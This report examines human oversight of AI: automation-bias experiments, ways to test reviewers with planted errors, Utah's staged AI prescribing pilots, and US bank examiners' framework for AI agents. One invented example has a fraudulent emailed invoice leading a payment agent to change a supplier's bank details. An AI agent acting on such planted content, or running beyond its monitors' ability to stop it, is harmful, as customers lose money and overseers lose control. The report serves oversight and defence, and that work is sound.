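*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to the same accuracy while changing how much evidence people require before they decide. Expertise in the subject does not prevent this change. An organisation that redesigned its reviewers' screen and measured only accuracy could therefore miss a change in the mix of mistakes they make.

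### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias varies widely between experiments. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

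Other medical experiments found that doctors adopted AI errors much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 readings, a doctor made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2% of all readings but about 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The second percentage is more useful for assessing oversight, because it covers only the readings in which there was an AI error to catch.

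### Which remedies help

Giving reviewers an explanation of the AI's output is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers a possible reason. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an output easy to check, but they can also increase it. A loan officer can quickly verify that an applicant missed three payments, but has nothing to look up if the explanation is that the applicant's "overall profile" is risky, even though that sounds like a reason.

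Citations can have a similar drawback. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they thought a source cited by the model supported its answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% instead of 34%) but less likely to resist incorrect advice (35% instead of 92%). The citations seem to have made the physicians more likely to agree, whether or not the model was right. However, the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have approved of a source because they already believed the answer.

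Explanations may work better if people also learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range of uncertainty included no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

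In an article in The Parliament Magazine calling for mandatory oversight tests, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even though they had used it for several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers, and of showing them the system's confidence, as inconsistent.

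Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Deciding first also gives the organisation a record of the reviewer's judgement before the AI could influence it. In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues gave some doctors the AI's opinion before they formed their own and others after. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but the doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Deciding first may therefore protect a reviewer's independence without making the final decision more accurate than the AI's.

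The evidence on longer review is indirect, because researchers have more often put people under time pressure than given them extra time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It did not detect more frequent bias under time pressure, perhaps because there were too few cases, but the resulting errors appeared to be more severe. Doubling review time might therefore make an organisation's mistakes less severe without making them less frequent.

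Making mistakes easier to correct may cost less than giving reviewers more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Birch's "confirm" button may have the same effect, because it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

None of these experiments tested whether regularly planting errors among the cases would keep reviewers alert.

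### Objections to laboratory evidence

The professionals in the JRC experiment also had complaints about it. Recruiters thought income was irrelevant to hiring, and bankers thought education was irrelevant to lending. They wanted finer grades, fuller explanations and, in some cases, a CV. They also considered the interview the most important part of a real decision, but the experiment summarised it in one word, such as "good". Adding numbers for five minutes is also a poor substitute for a job, and the average bonus of about €6 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers is small compared with the incentives in a real career.

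In the experiment's defence, the participants were working professionals, the applicants were real people, and both could gain or lose money. The interviewees also found the set-up relevant to their work. The experiment is better evidence that freedom to reject advice does not guarantee fairness than of how much discrimination would occur at a particular bank.

Berger and colleagues object more generally that experiments have tested people under conditions that make learning difficult. The typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Someone who has used a system for two years may know its weaknesses far better than a participant who started using it ten minutes ago.

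This is a good reason not to treat the averages as a limit on what people can do. But many workplaces don't provide feedback either. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid, and an employer learns little about the people it didn't hire. Experience without feedback could make reviewers less careful, if a long run of plausible results convinces them that the system is always right.

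The AI's suggestions were also wrong more often in the mammogram experiment (30%) than in the pathology trial (2.3%). Frequent errors might make people suspicious, so reviewers at work, who see few, could do worse than the radiologists did. But the researchers may have planted errors that were more misleading than those a real system makes, in which case reviewers at work could do better. An organisation can find out how well its own reviewers catch errors only by testing them with realistic errors at a realistic rate.

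### A test without a pass mark

NIST calls on organisations to assess their oversight, and the AI Act requires that oversight be effective. Signal detection offers a way to measure that effectiveness. An organisation can plant known errors among its cases, then report what share of these errors its reviewers catch and what share of correct results they overturn.

A test of whether reviewers catch AI errors needs enough planted errors to measure the catch rate with useful precision. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 54%. A test with ten errors per person could identify a reviewer who never objects, but it would be a poor way to rank the others.

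The test also requires someone to know which outputs are wrong, which is easy for a misread invoice and much harder for an unfair hiring recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether a deployer's overseers would have to adopt the provider's idea of fairness. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has affected a decision or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. For discrimination, an organisation can partly avoid the problem by giving reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality. It can then measure whether that difference changes their decisions without establishing who deserved each job.

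ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends not relying on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Neither NIST nor Article 14 specifies what result would count as failure. The reviewer who catches 20 errors and overturns 95 correct results would fail if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, because review would raise the total number of mistakes from 50 to 125. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a wrongly overturned result, the same reviewer would pass, because the total harm would fall from 500 units to 395 (30 × 10 + 95). To set a pass mark, the benefits office would have to decide how many fraudulent claims it is willing to pay to prevent one wrongful suspension.

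## A prescribing AI in Utah with review in stages

Utah has set a pass mark that an AI system must reach before people may review its work less closely. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and issues their first prescription. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but since 2024 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to relax such a rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The state uses these pilots to find out whether it should change the rule.

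KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how the service works. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients then check in every week, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

### The terms of the pilot

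The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is the fullest public account of the rules. In stage 1, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Nolla can apply for stage 2 once the physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops, which are rules that require it to block a case or pass it to a doctor. In stage 2, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them every week. In stage 3, physicians audit a monthly sample of at least 10% and review every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

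Sources differ on how many patients each stage covers and how often physicians check a sample afterwards. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for Becker's Hospital Review, that stage 1 covers the first 100 patients, that stage 2 runs up to the 500th, and that physicians then check a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that stage 2 covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. The office mentions only "hundreds of cases" and a monthly sample, perhaps because it was describing its model for such pilots in general.

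The AI may prescribe only a few creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and no oral medicine. It must stop if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid a drug. Patients can ask at any time for a free video or phone consultation with a physician.

Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Nolla also sends the office monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, referrals and complaints. Outside auditors examine its decision logs, with patients' identities removed. The office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

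A patient harmed by a prescription can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must also have insurance for such claims or be able to pay them itself.

Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even when no physician has seen it. This could make the physician the kind of scapegoat that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Utah dealt with this problem in an earlier pilot run by the company Doctronic. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI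 authorised. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, all parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The protection seems fair to the physician, but it is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance to the public that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".

### How closely it matches the two frameworks

The office's FAQ mentions neither the EU guidelines nor the NIST framework, and neither do the opening sections of Nolla's agreement. Doctronic's proposal cites a NIST standard, but one for checking a patient's identity. So although the acne pilot resembles the two frameworks, it is not presented as an application of them.

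The guidelines describe human-in-the-loop as the ability to step in, but stage 1 is stricter because two people must approve each prescription. Stages 2 and 3 are closer to human-on-the-loop, although the monitoring comes late. In stage 2, a patient could use the wrong cream for a week before a physician looks at the case, and in stage 3 a physician may never look at it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the physicians exercise control in stage 1 and mostly oversight after that. The state office is in command throughout, because it decides whether the AI may prescribe at all and whether Nolla may move to lighter review.

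Utah's sequence fits the expert group's principle that less oversight calls for more testing, although the group did not suggest moving from one mode of oversight to another as evidence builds up.

Utah is more specific than NIST's Manage 2.4 about shutting down a failing system. It names the events that trigger a pause, allows 24 hours for the report and specifies what happens next. The complaints, audits and consultations with physicians also cover much of the monitoring plan in Manage 4.1. Utah is less clear about recovery. The FAQ doesn't explain what Nolla has to prove before the AI may prescribe again, or whether Nolla returns to stage 1 if agreement later falls below 95%.

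### The renewal pilots and the medical board

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the details against a prescription database. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

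| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnoses acne and starts treatment | Renews a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Drugs | A few creams and gels | 191 drugs at seven months |
| Approval beforehand | Two physicians, for the first 100 patients | A physician, for the first 250 prescriptions in each medication group |
| Review afterwards | Weekly | Soon after the AI issues the renewal |
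| Long-term check | Monthly sample of at least 10% | Random sample of about 10% |

The figure of 10% for Doctronic comes from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot.

The state has tightened Doctronic's terms. At first the company could move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so it might have qualified mostly on renewals of blood pressure tablets, with hardly any of antidepressants. Now each medication group has to reach 250, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The FAQ gives no reason.

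On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. The two officials in charge answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the pilot was therefore already operating safely. They invited the board to examine the data with them and reminded it that its role was advisory.

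This answered the worry about patients in April, but it addressed the board's larger concern less fully, because the first phase is meant to reach a point where physicians no longer review every renewal. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted. The board has also set up a working group that meets the office regularly to discuss proposals, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot.

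Other physicians object to the principle. *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), a forum post that reproduces a news summary, reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, thinks such tools should not practise medicine autonomously. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said Utah's renewal pilot in effect gave a medical licence to something that is not human. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), Bressman does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but thinks such systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

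The office replies that an agreement covers one product and one set of tasks for a limited time, which is much narrower than a licence. The companies argue that the AI would improve access to care. Fadul would rather have dermatologists treat melanoma than spend their days on basic acne, and Doctronic's co-founder points to the deaths caused by patients not taking their medicine. These are good reasons to run a trial, but they do not show how much review the AI needs.

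There are few results so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, states that the office had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's AI and the clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, although the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. No results from Nolla's pilot appear to be public.

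A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions with review in similar stages. Its AI must refer patients to a person if they show any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which seems slow for someone who is suicidal.

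### What each stage can show

Suppose Nolla's physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, and each case is equally likely to go wrong, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. At an error rate of 3% that chance is just under 5%, so 100 prescriptions without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. When no errors are found, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. One error in the first 100 would raise the limit from about 3% to 4.7%.

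It therefore matters whether Doctronic counts 250 renewals in total or in each medication group. With no errors in 250 renewals, the overall error rate is probably below 1.2%. But if those renewals were spread evenly over ten medication groups, each group would have only 25, and its error rate could still be as high as 11%.

Nolla can advance with up to five disagreements in 100 cases, since the target is 95% agreement. With only 100 cases, an AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing by luck.

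Agreement also differs from accuracy. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinicians chose compatible treatments in 99.2% of cases but the same leading diagnosis in only 81%. A company could report either figure as its agreement rate. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them, so some disagreements are the clinician's mistake.

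Meeting the rule on hard stops proves little if few patients should have triggered one, even though the rule allows no misses and so sounds stricter than the agreement target. If five of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI stopped all five, it might still miss up to 45% of such cases in the long run. A hard stop for pregnancy also depends on the patient knowing about the pregnancy and reporting it, and the physicians may have no way to discover a wrong answer.

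In stage 3 the physicians no longer see most cases. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a 10% sample, using invented numbers of prescriptions.

| Prescriptions per month | Cases in the sample | Chance of including an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 18% | 2% |
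| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 95% | 26% |

Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases gives the least information about the smallest pilots, because the chance of finding an error depends on the number of cases sampled, not their share of the total. If a pilot issued 200 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a year of monthly samples would have a 91% chance of including an error, but by then about 24 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The press and the state disagree about the timing of the samples, which matters because twenty cases a week would give a 55% chance of including an error within four weeks, compared with 18% for twenty a month. Setting a minimum number of cases per sample would be a simple improvement.

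All these figures assume that the physicians notice every error in the cases they review, and the experiments in the previous section give little reason to expect that. If they notice only half, a run of 100 prescriptions with no detected errors is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%, and the chance that the monthly sample of 20 reveals a problem falls from 18% to 10%. Having two physicians in stage 1 should help, provided they don't make the same mistakes. But according to KSL, they review the AI's recommendation, so they probably see its answer before settling on their own.

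Utah sets a pass mark for the AI, but the office's published rules set none for the physicians whose judgement the state uses to measure it. Physicians who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement and advance Nolla to stage 2. The office could guard against this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, or by having one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

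The calculations also assume that the AI and its patients stay the same. If Nolla retrains the system after stage 1, or attracts patients with different skin or illnesses, the first 100 cases are weaker evidence of how it will perform in the next 100.

### Why these rules were easy to write

Much of the precision comes from the choice of task. With so few drugs and a short list of exclusions, a reviewer can compare the AI's choice with their own and count the differences. This would be harder for the benefits office, because two honest caseworkers may disagree about what counts as suspicious.

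Mistakes are also usually mild and visible. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient will often notice and can report it at the weekly check-in. These reports give Nolla a second way to find errors the physicians missed, whereas a lender gets no such feedback on the people it refuses.

The law also gave the state a strong position, because Nolla could not prescribe without permission. Before the first patient enrolled, the office could therefore demand targets, reports and the power to stop the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to supply a working demonstration for the office to test. By contrast, an employer usually needs no permission to use software it has bought to sort job applications.

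The same approach would be much harder to use for riskier medicine. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. The office writes that it requires more evidence as the risk rises, but the number of cases needed grows quickly. To show that fewer than one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, Nolla would need about 3,000 in a row without an error. With two physicians checking each one, that is about 6,000 reviews before the AI could issue its first prescription alone.

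## AI agents in banks and the US examiners' framework

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. In a bank, it might change a customer's records or send a payment. Reviewers seldom get anything from an agent as compact as a prescription, which a physician in Utah can read in full before it goes to the pharmacy.

### How much one reviewer can check

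Cedar, an invented bank, has an agent that pays suppliers on behalf of small businesses. The agent takes about 20 actions per invoice, including opening the email, reading the amount, looking for a matching order, finding the supplier's account number, choosing a date and sending the money. It handles 100 invoices in an eight-hour day, or about 2,000 actions.

If employees spent 30 seconds on each action, the review would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Cedar would need two people working a full day without a break, and a third for 40 minutes. Staff who took ten minutes per invoice could pay all 100 themselves in the same time, so the agent would save no labour. At two minutes per action, the time Birch allows its loan officers for each case, the review would need more than eight people.

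Cedar could have an employee check only the 100 finished payments, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. But the employee would see only the results, not the steps behind them. For example, a fraudster might email an invoice in the name of Harlow Plumbing, a real supplier, with new bank details, and the agent might update Harlow's record at its sixth action. The final screen would show the right name, a plausible amount and the wrong account number, and the employee would probably not know the right number from memory.

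Small error rates also add up over many steps. If the agent gets each action right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so about two payments a day would contain a mistake. At 99.5% per action, nearly ten would. A good agent may notice and correct some of its mistakes, but an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step.

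Monitoring the agent takes less labour than approving its work, but the agent keeps making payments while the supervisor works out what is wrong. Cedar's agent makes 12.5 payments an hour. If they average $4,000 and a fault affects every one, about six payments, worth about $25,000, will go out in the half hour a supervisor might need to notice the fault and stop the agent. If the agent ran at the same pace overnight with nobody on duty, a fault at 8 p.m. would affect 150 payments, worth $600,000, by 8 a.m.

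Financial firms have told regulators much the same. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's record of meetings with regulated firms, according to which AI agents "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop. The firms wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They had an interest in saying this because they would have to pay for the reviewers, but the arithmetic supports their position.

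### The gap that the April guidance left

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 17 April 2026 it joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies' definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software. Cedar's agent would therefore have been outside the guidance whether it ran on a language model or on simple fixed rules.

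The guidance would not have bound Cedar anyway, because the agencies wrote that they would not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

Certavixx Technologies, which sells technology to banks, warned of this gap in a response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It said an agent may be too complex for a bank's ordinary inventory of models, yet belong to no other department. Specialists in cybersecurity, data and purchasing would each examine a part of it, and nobody would be responsible for the authority the bank had delegated to the whole. Certavixx wants banks to assess the entire system that decides and acts, not just the model inside it. The company may gain from such a change, but the problem it describes is real. At Cedar, the model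 might read every invoice correctly, and the damage could still come from the agent's permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

### The framework of November 2026

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a new framework. *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing it, describes the framework as support for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework applies to ordinary banking activities, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC expects to update it regularly as the technology changes.

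The framework is not enforceable. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC set no new expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess themselves against the document. The wording is cautious even in the overarching principle, under which a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. An examiner who found Cedar's staff approving payments without reading them would therefore have to rely on the bank's existing duties, which the OCC says still apply when AI adds to an operational, compliance or credit risk.

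Banks' lawyers are nevertheless reading the framework closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says the framework shows what examiners may consider. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports similar advice from Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli. Banks can start by documenting what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. Boyd also urged them to review vendor contracts and incident plans, particularly where agents can alter account records or execute transactions. The framework may therefore change what banks document even though they need not follow it, because few want to meet an examiner unprepared.

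Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own guide for examiners, with questions, documents and risk tiers.

The OCC's framework overlaps a good deal with NIST's. Naming accountable people resembles Govern 2.1, for example, and arrangements for suspending an agent resemble Manage 2.4. A bank that had already done this work under NIST's framework could probably show the same files to an examiner. However, the OCC does not present its framework as an application of NIST's, and its executive summary refers to the April guidance and the executive order on super intelligence but not to NIST.

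The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. If a bank made the same disclosure, an examiner would presumably ask who the human was and how long they spent on the review.

### Ranking an agent by what it can do

The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

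The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank may weigh when classifying a use. The table applies these factors to Cedar's agent and to a drafting assistant that runs on the same model.

| Factor | Payment agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | Money leaves a customer's account | A colleague reads a poor draft |
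| Reversibility | Cedar may not get the money back | Someone rewrites the draft |
| Customer and financial impact | Direct loss, possibly for many customers | Little, unless someone sends the draft out |
| Autonomy | Completes payments by itself | Waits for a person to use the text |
| Data sensitivity | Invoices and account numbers | Whatever staff paste into it |
| Explainability and provenance | Same model, same supplier | Same model, same supplier |
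| Scope of permissions | Edits supplier records and sends money | Writes text |
| Interdependencies | Customers' accounting software and payment networks | Few |

Cedar's agent belongs in the bank's tier for its most consequential uses, and the drafting assistant belongs near the bottom. A ranking by sophistication would have placed them about equally. Cedar can also use the factors to find ways to lower the risk without changing the model. If the agent could prepare payments but not send them, or could not edit bank details, several rows of the table would show much lower risk.

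Counting human oversight as a factor is more questionable, because Cedar could add a "confirm" button, report that an employee approves every payment, and place the agent in a lower tier with less testing. The US personnel office's advice on hiring software has the same weakness.

The OCC's approach is defensible because a person who really checks payments makes the agent less dangerous, and a ranking that ignored this would give banks no reason to employ such a person. Cedar could get most of both benefits by first ranking the agent as if nobody checked its payments, then lowering the tier only after a test shows that its reviewers catch errors.

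The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and says it does not mean to imply that banks must add up their AI risks. Banks already have departments for fraud, credit and operations, so a separate category could duplicate their work. But assessing agents separately can miss a weakness they share. If Cedar ran 50 agents, each of which could lose $25,000 before someone stopped it, a fault in the model they all used could cost $1.25 million. The interdependencies row is the natural place to record a shared weakness like this, provided someone at Cedar looks at all 50 agents together.

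### In the loop and on the loop, for examiners

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before the system carries it out. The European guidelines are less strict, requiring only that a person be able to intervene in each decision. An international bank could therefore describe an agent as human-in-the-loop in its European policy, and an American examiner could disagree.

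Human-on-the-loop generally means active monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene, which closes the gap in the guidelines' definition. The word "practical" is the most useful to an examiner, because a supervisor at Cedar who is allowed to stop the agent but has to phone the supplier's help desk to do it lacks that practical ability.

A bank may choose between prior approval and monitoring based on a use's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. For Cedar, these factors conflict. Payments are hard to reverse, which favours prior approval, but the volume of 2,000 actions a day favours monitoring. The OCC leaves the bank to resolve such conflicts.

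The OCC lists these human controls under both "control", which covers preventing unsafe actions, and "oversight", which covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. Manheim and Homewood would separate the two more sharply, but the double listing is at least a reminder to banks that their reviewers may have to do both jobs.

### The payment agent and the five questions

The OCC's considerations cover all five questions asked throughout this report. In the next table, the middle column draws on Morrison Foerster's summary, and the last column gives examples of evidence that Cedar could offer.

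| Question | What an examiner may consider | Evidence from Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | Accountable executives, an owner for each use and a complete inventory | Names, deputies and working hours |
| What can they see? | Monitoring in real time, of average performance and of rare but harmful events | The reviewer's screen, including changes to bank details |
| What can they do? | Authority and practical ability to intervene; arrangements for suspension and recovery | A list of who can hold a payment and who can stop the agent |
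| When must they act? | Documented circumstances for human review or suspension; thresholds and escalation | The thresholds, and the times when the agent crossed them |
| How does the bank show that it works? | Testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge | Results of drills and of tests with planted errors |

The attention to rare events is particularly useful for payments. An agent that pays 99.9% of invoices correctly looks excellent on a monthly chart, even if one of its errors is a transfer large enough to bankrupt a customer.

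Cedar's hardest decision would be when a human has to step in. A bank may document when an agent needs human review, but the framework sets no binding threshold, so Cedar has to choose its own. It could start with the loss it is prepared to accept. If that is $10,000 and the agent sends $50,000 an hour, the supervisor has 12 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. Cedar can then run a drill to test whether 12 minutes is realistic. If the supervisor takes 30 minutes, Cedar has to slow the agent down, lower its spending limit or accept a larger loss.

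For more consequential or autonomous uses, the OCC suggests that banks test how they detect, contain and suspend a failing system, and how they keep services running and recover afterwards. Cedar should therefore also rehearse recovering after the agent is stopped. If it is stopped halfway through 15 invoices, someone has to work out which suppliers it has already paid.

The same planning may cover agents the bank does not own. A customer's agent could log in to Cedar and ask for a transfer, and Cedar would have no control over how the customer supervised it. Cedar could still decide what such an agent may request through its channels and when to call the customer.

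### Control that agents make hard to keep

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act assumes a degree of control that is hard to keep over agents. Cedar's agent shows why this objection is serious, although the agent may not be a high-risk system under the Act. A lender's agent that gathered an applicant's records, assessed them and sent the refusal would raise the same difficulties.

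The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, but an agent's output is a chain of actions, and the harmful one may come long before the last. The overseer must also be able to override or reverse an output, but the money may be in another country by the time someone disagrees with a payment. A stop button must bring the system to a safe state, but if an agent stops after marking an invoice as paid and before paying it, the accounts will be wrong.

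Manheim and Homewood complain more broadly that the Act relies on oversight being effective without evidence that it is and without clearly defining what it requires. They cite Koulu's earlier warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every step. Providers may build oversight measures into the system, which could include a spending limit, and the overseer's abilities have to be only "appropriate and proportionate". On this reading, Article 14 doesn't demand the impossible, but a provider is free to decide that very little human control is proportionate for a very fast agent. The Act should lead to the opposite conclusion, since it requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. If nobody can supervise an agent at the speed it runs, the provider can make it slower or give it less to do.

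### Limits set in advance

Many people who build and sell agents would move human judgement earlier in the process. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) accepts that human controls must be "meaningful, not ceremonial", but considers manual review of every action impractical because agents work so fast. It concludes that in many cases people should design and enforce the limits within which an agent operates. IBM has a commercial reason to prefer this approach because it sells AI systems to banks, but the approach is still reasonable for actions that people can sort into safe and unsafe beforehand.

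Cedar could adopt three rules. An employee must approve any payment above $10,000 and any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past 30 days. Outside office hours, the agent may send no more than $20,000 in total. The last rule would cut the possible overnight loss from $600,000 to $20,000 without requiring night staff.

If the first two rules send 12 of the day's 100 payments to a person, Cedar can spend ten minutes on each, or two hours in total. Ten minutes is long enough to ring Harlow Plumbing on a number from an old invoice and ask whether it has changed banks. The other 88 payments go out without human review.

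Checking twelve payments carefully is better than glancing at all 100 only if the rules pick out enough of the faulty ones. Suppose that a 30-second check catches 20% of faulty payments and a ten-minute check catches 80%. If the rules send a share *r* of the faulty payments to a person, Cedar catches 0.8*r* of them, which exceeds 20% when *r* is above one quarter. Twelve payments chosen at random would include only about 12% of the faulty ones, so the rules have to be roughly twice as good as chance. A rule about new bank details probably meets that standard for this type of fraud, but it won't catch an agent that pays the same modest invoice twice.

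Cedar can find out what its rules miss by also sending the reviewer a few randomly chosen ordinary payments. It would then have a reason to change the rules before a customer complained. Without such checks, people might set the limits in a single meeting before launch and exercise no judgement afterwards.

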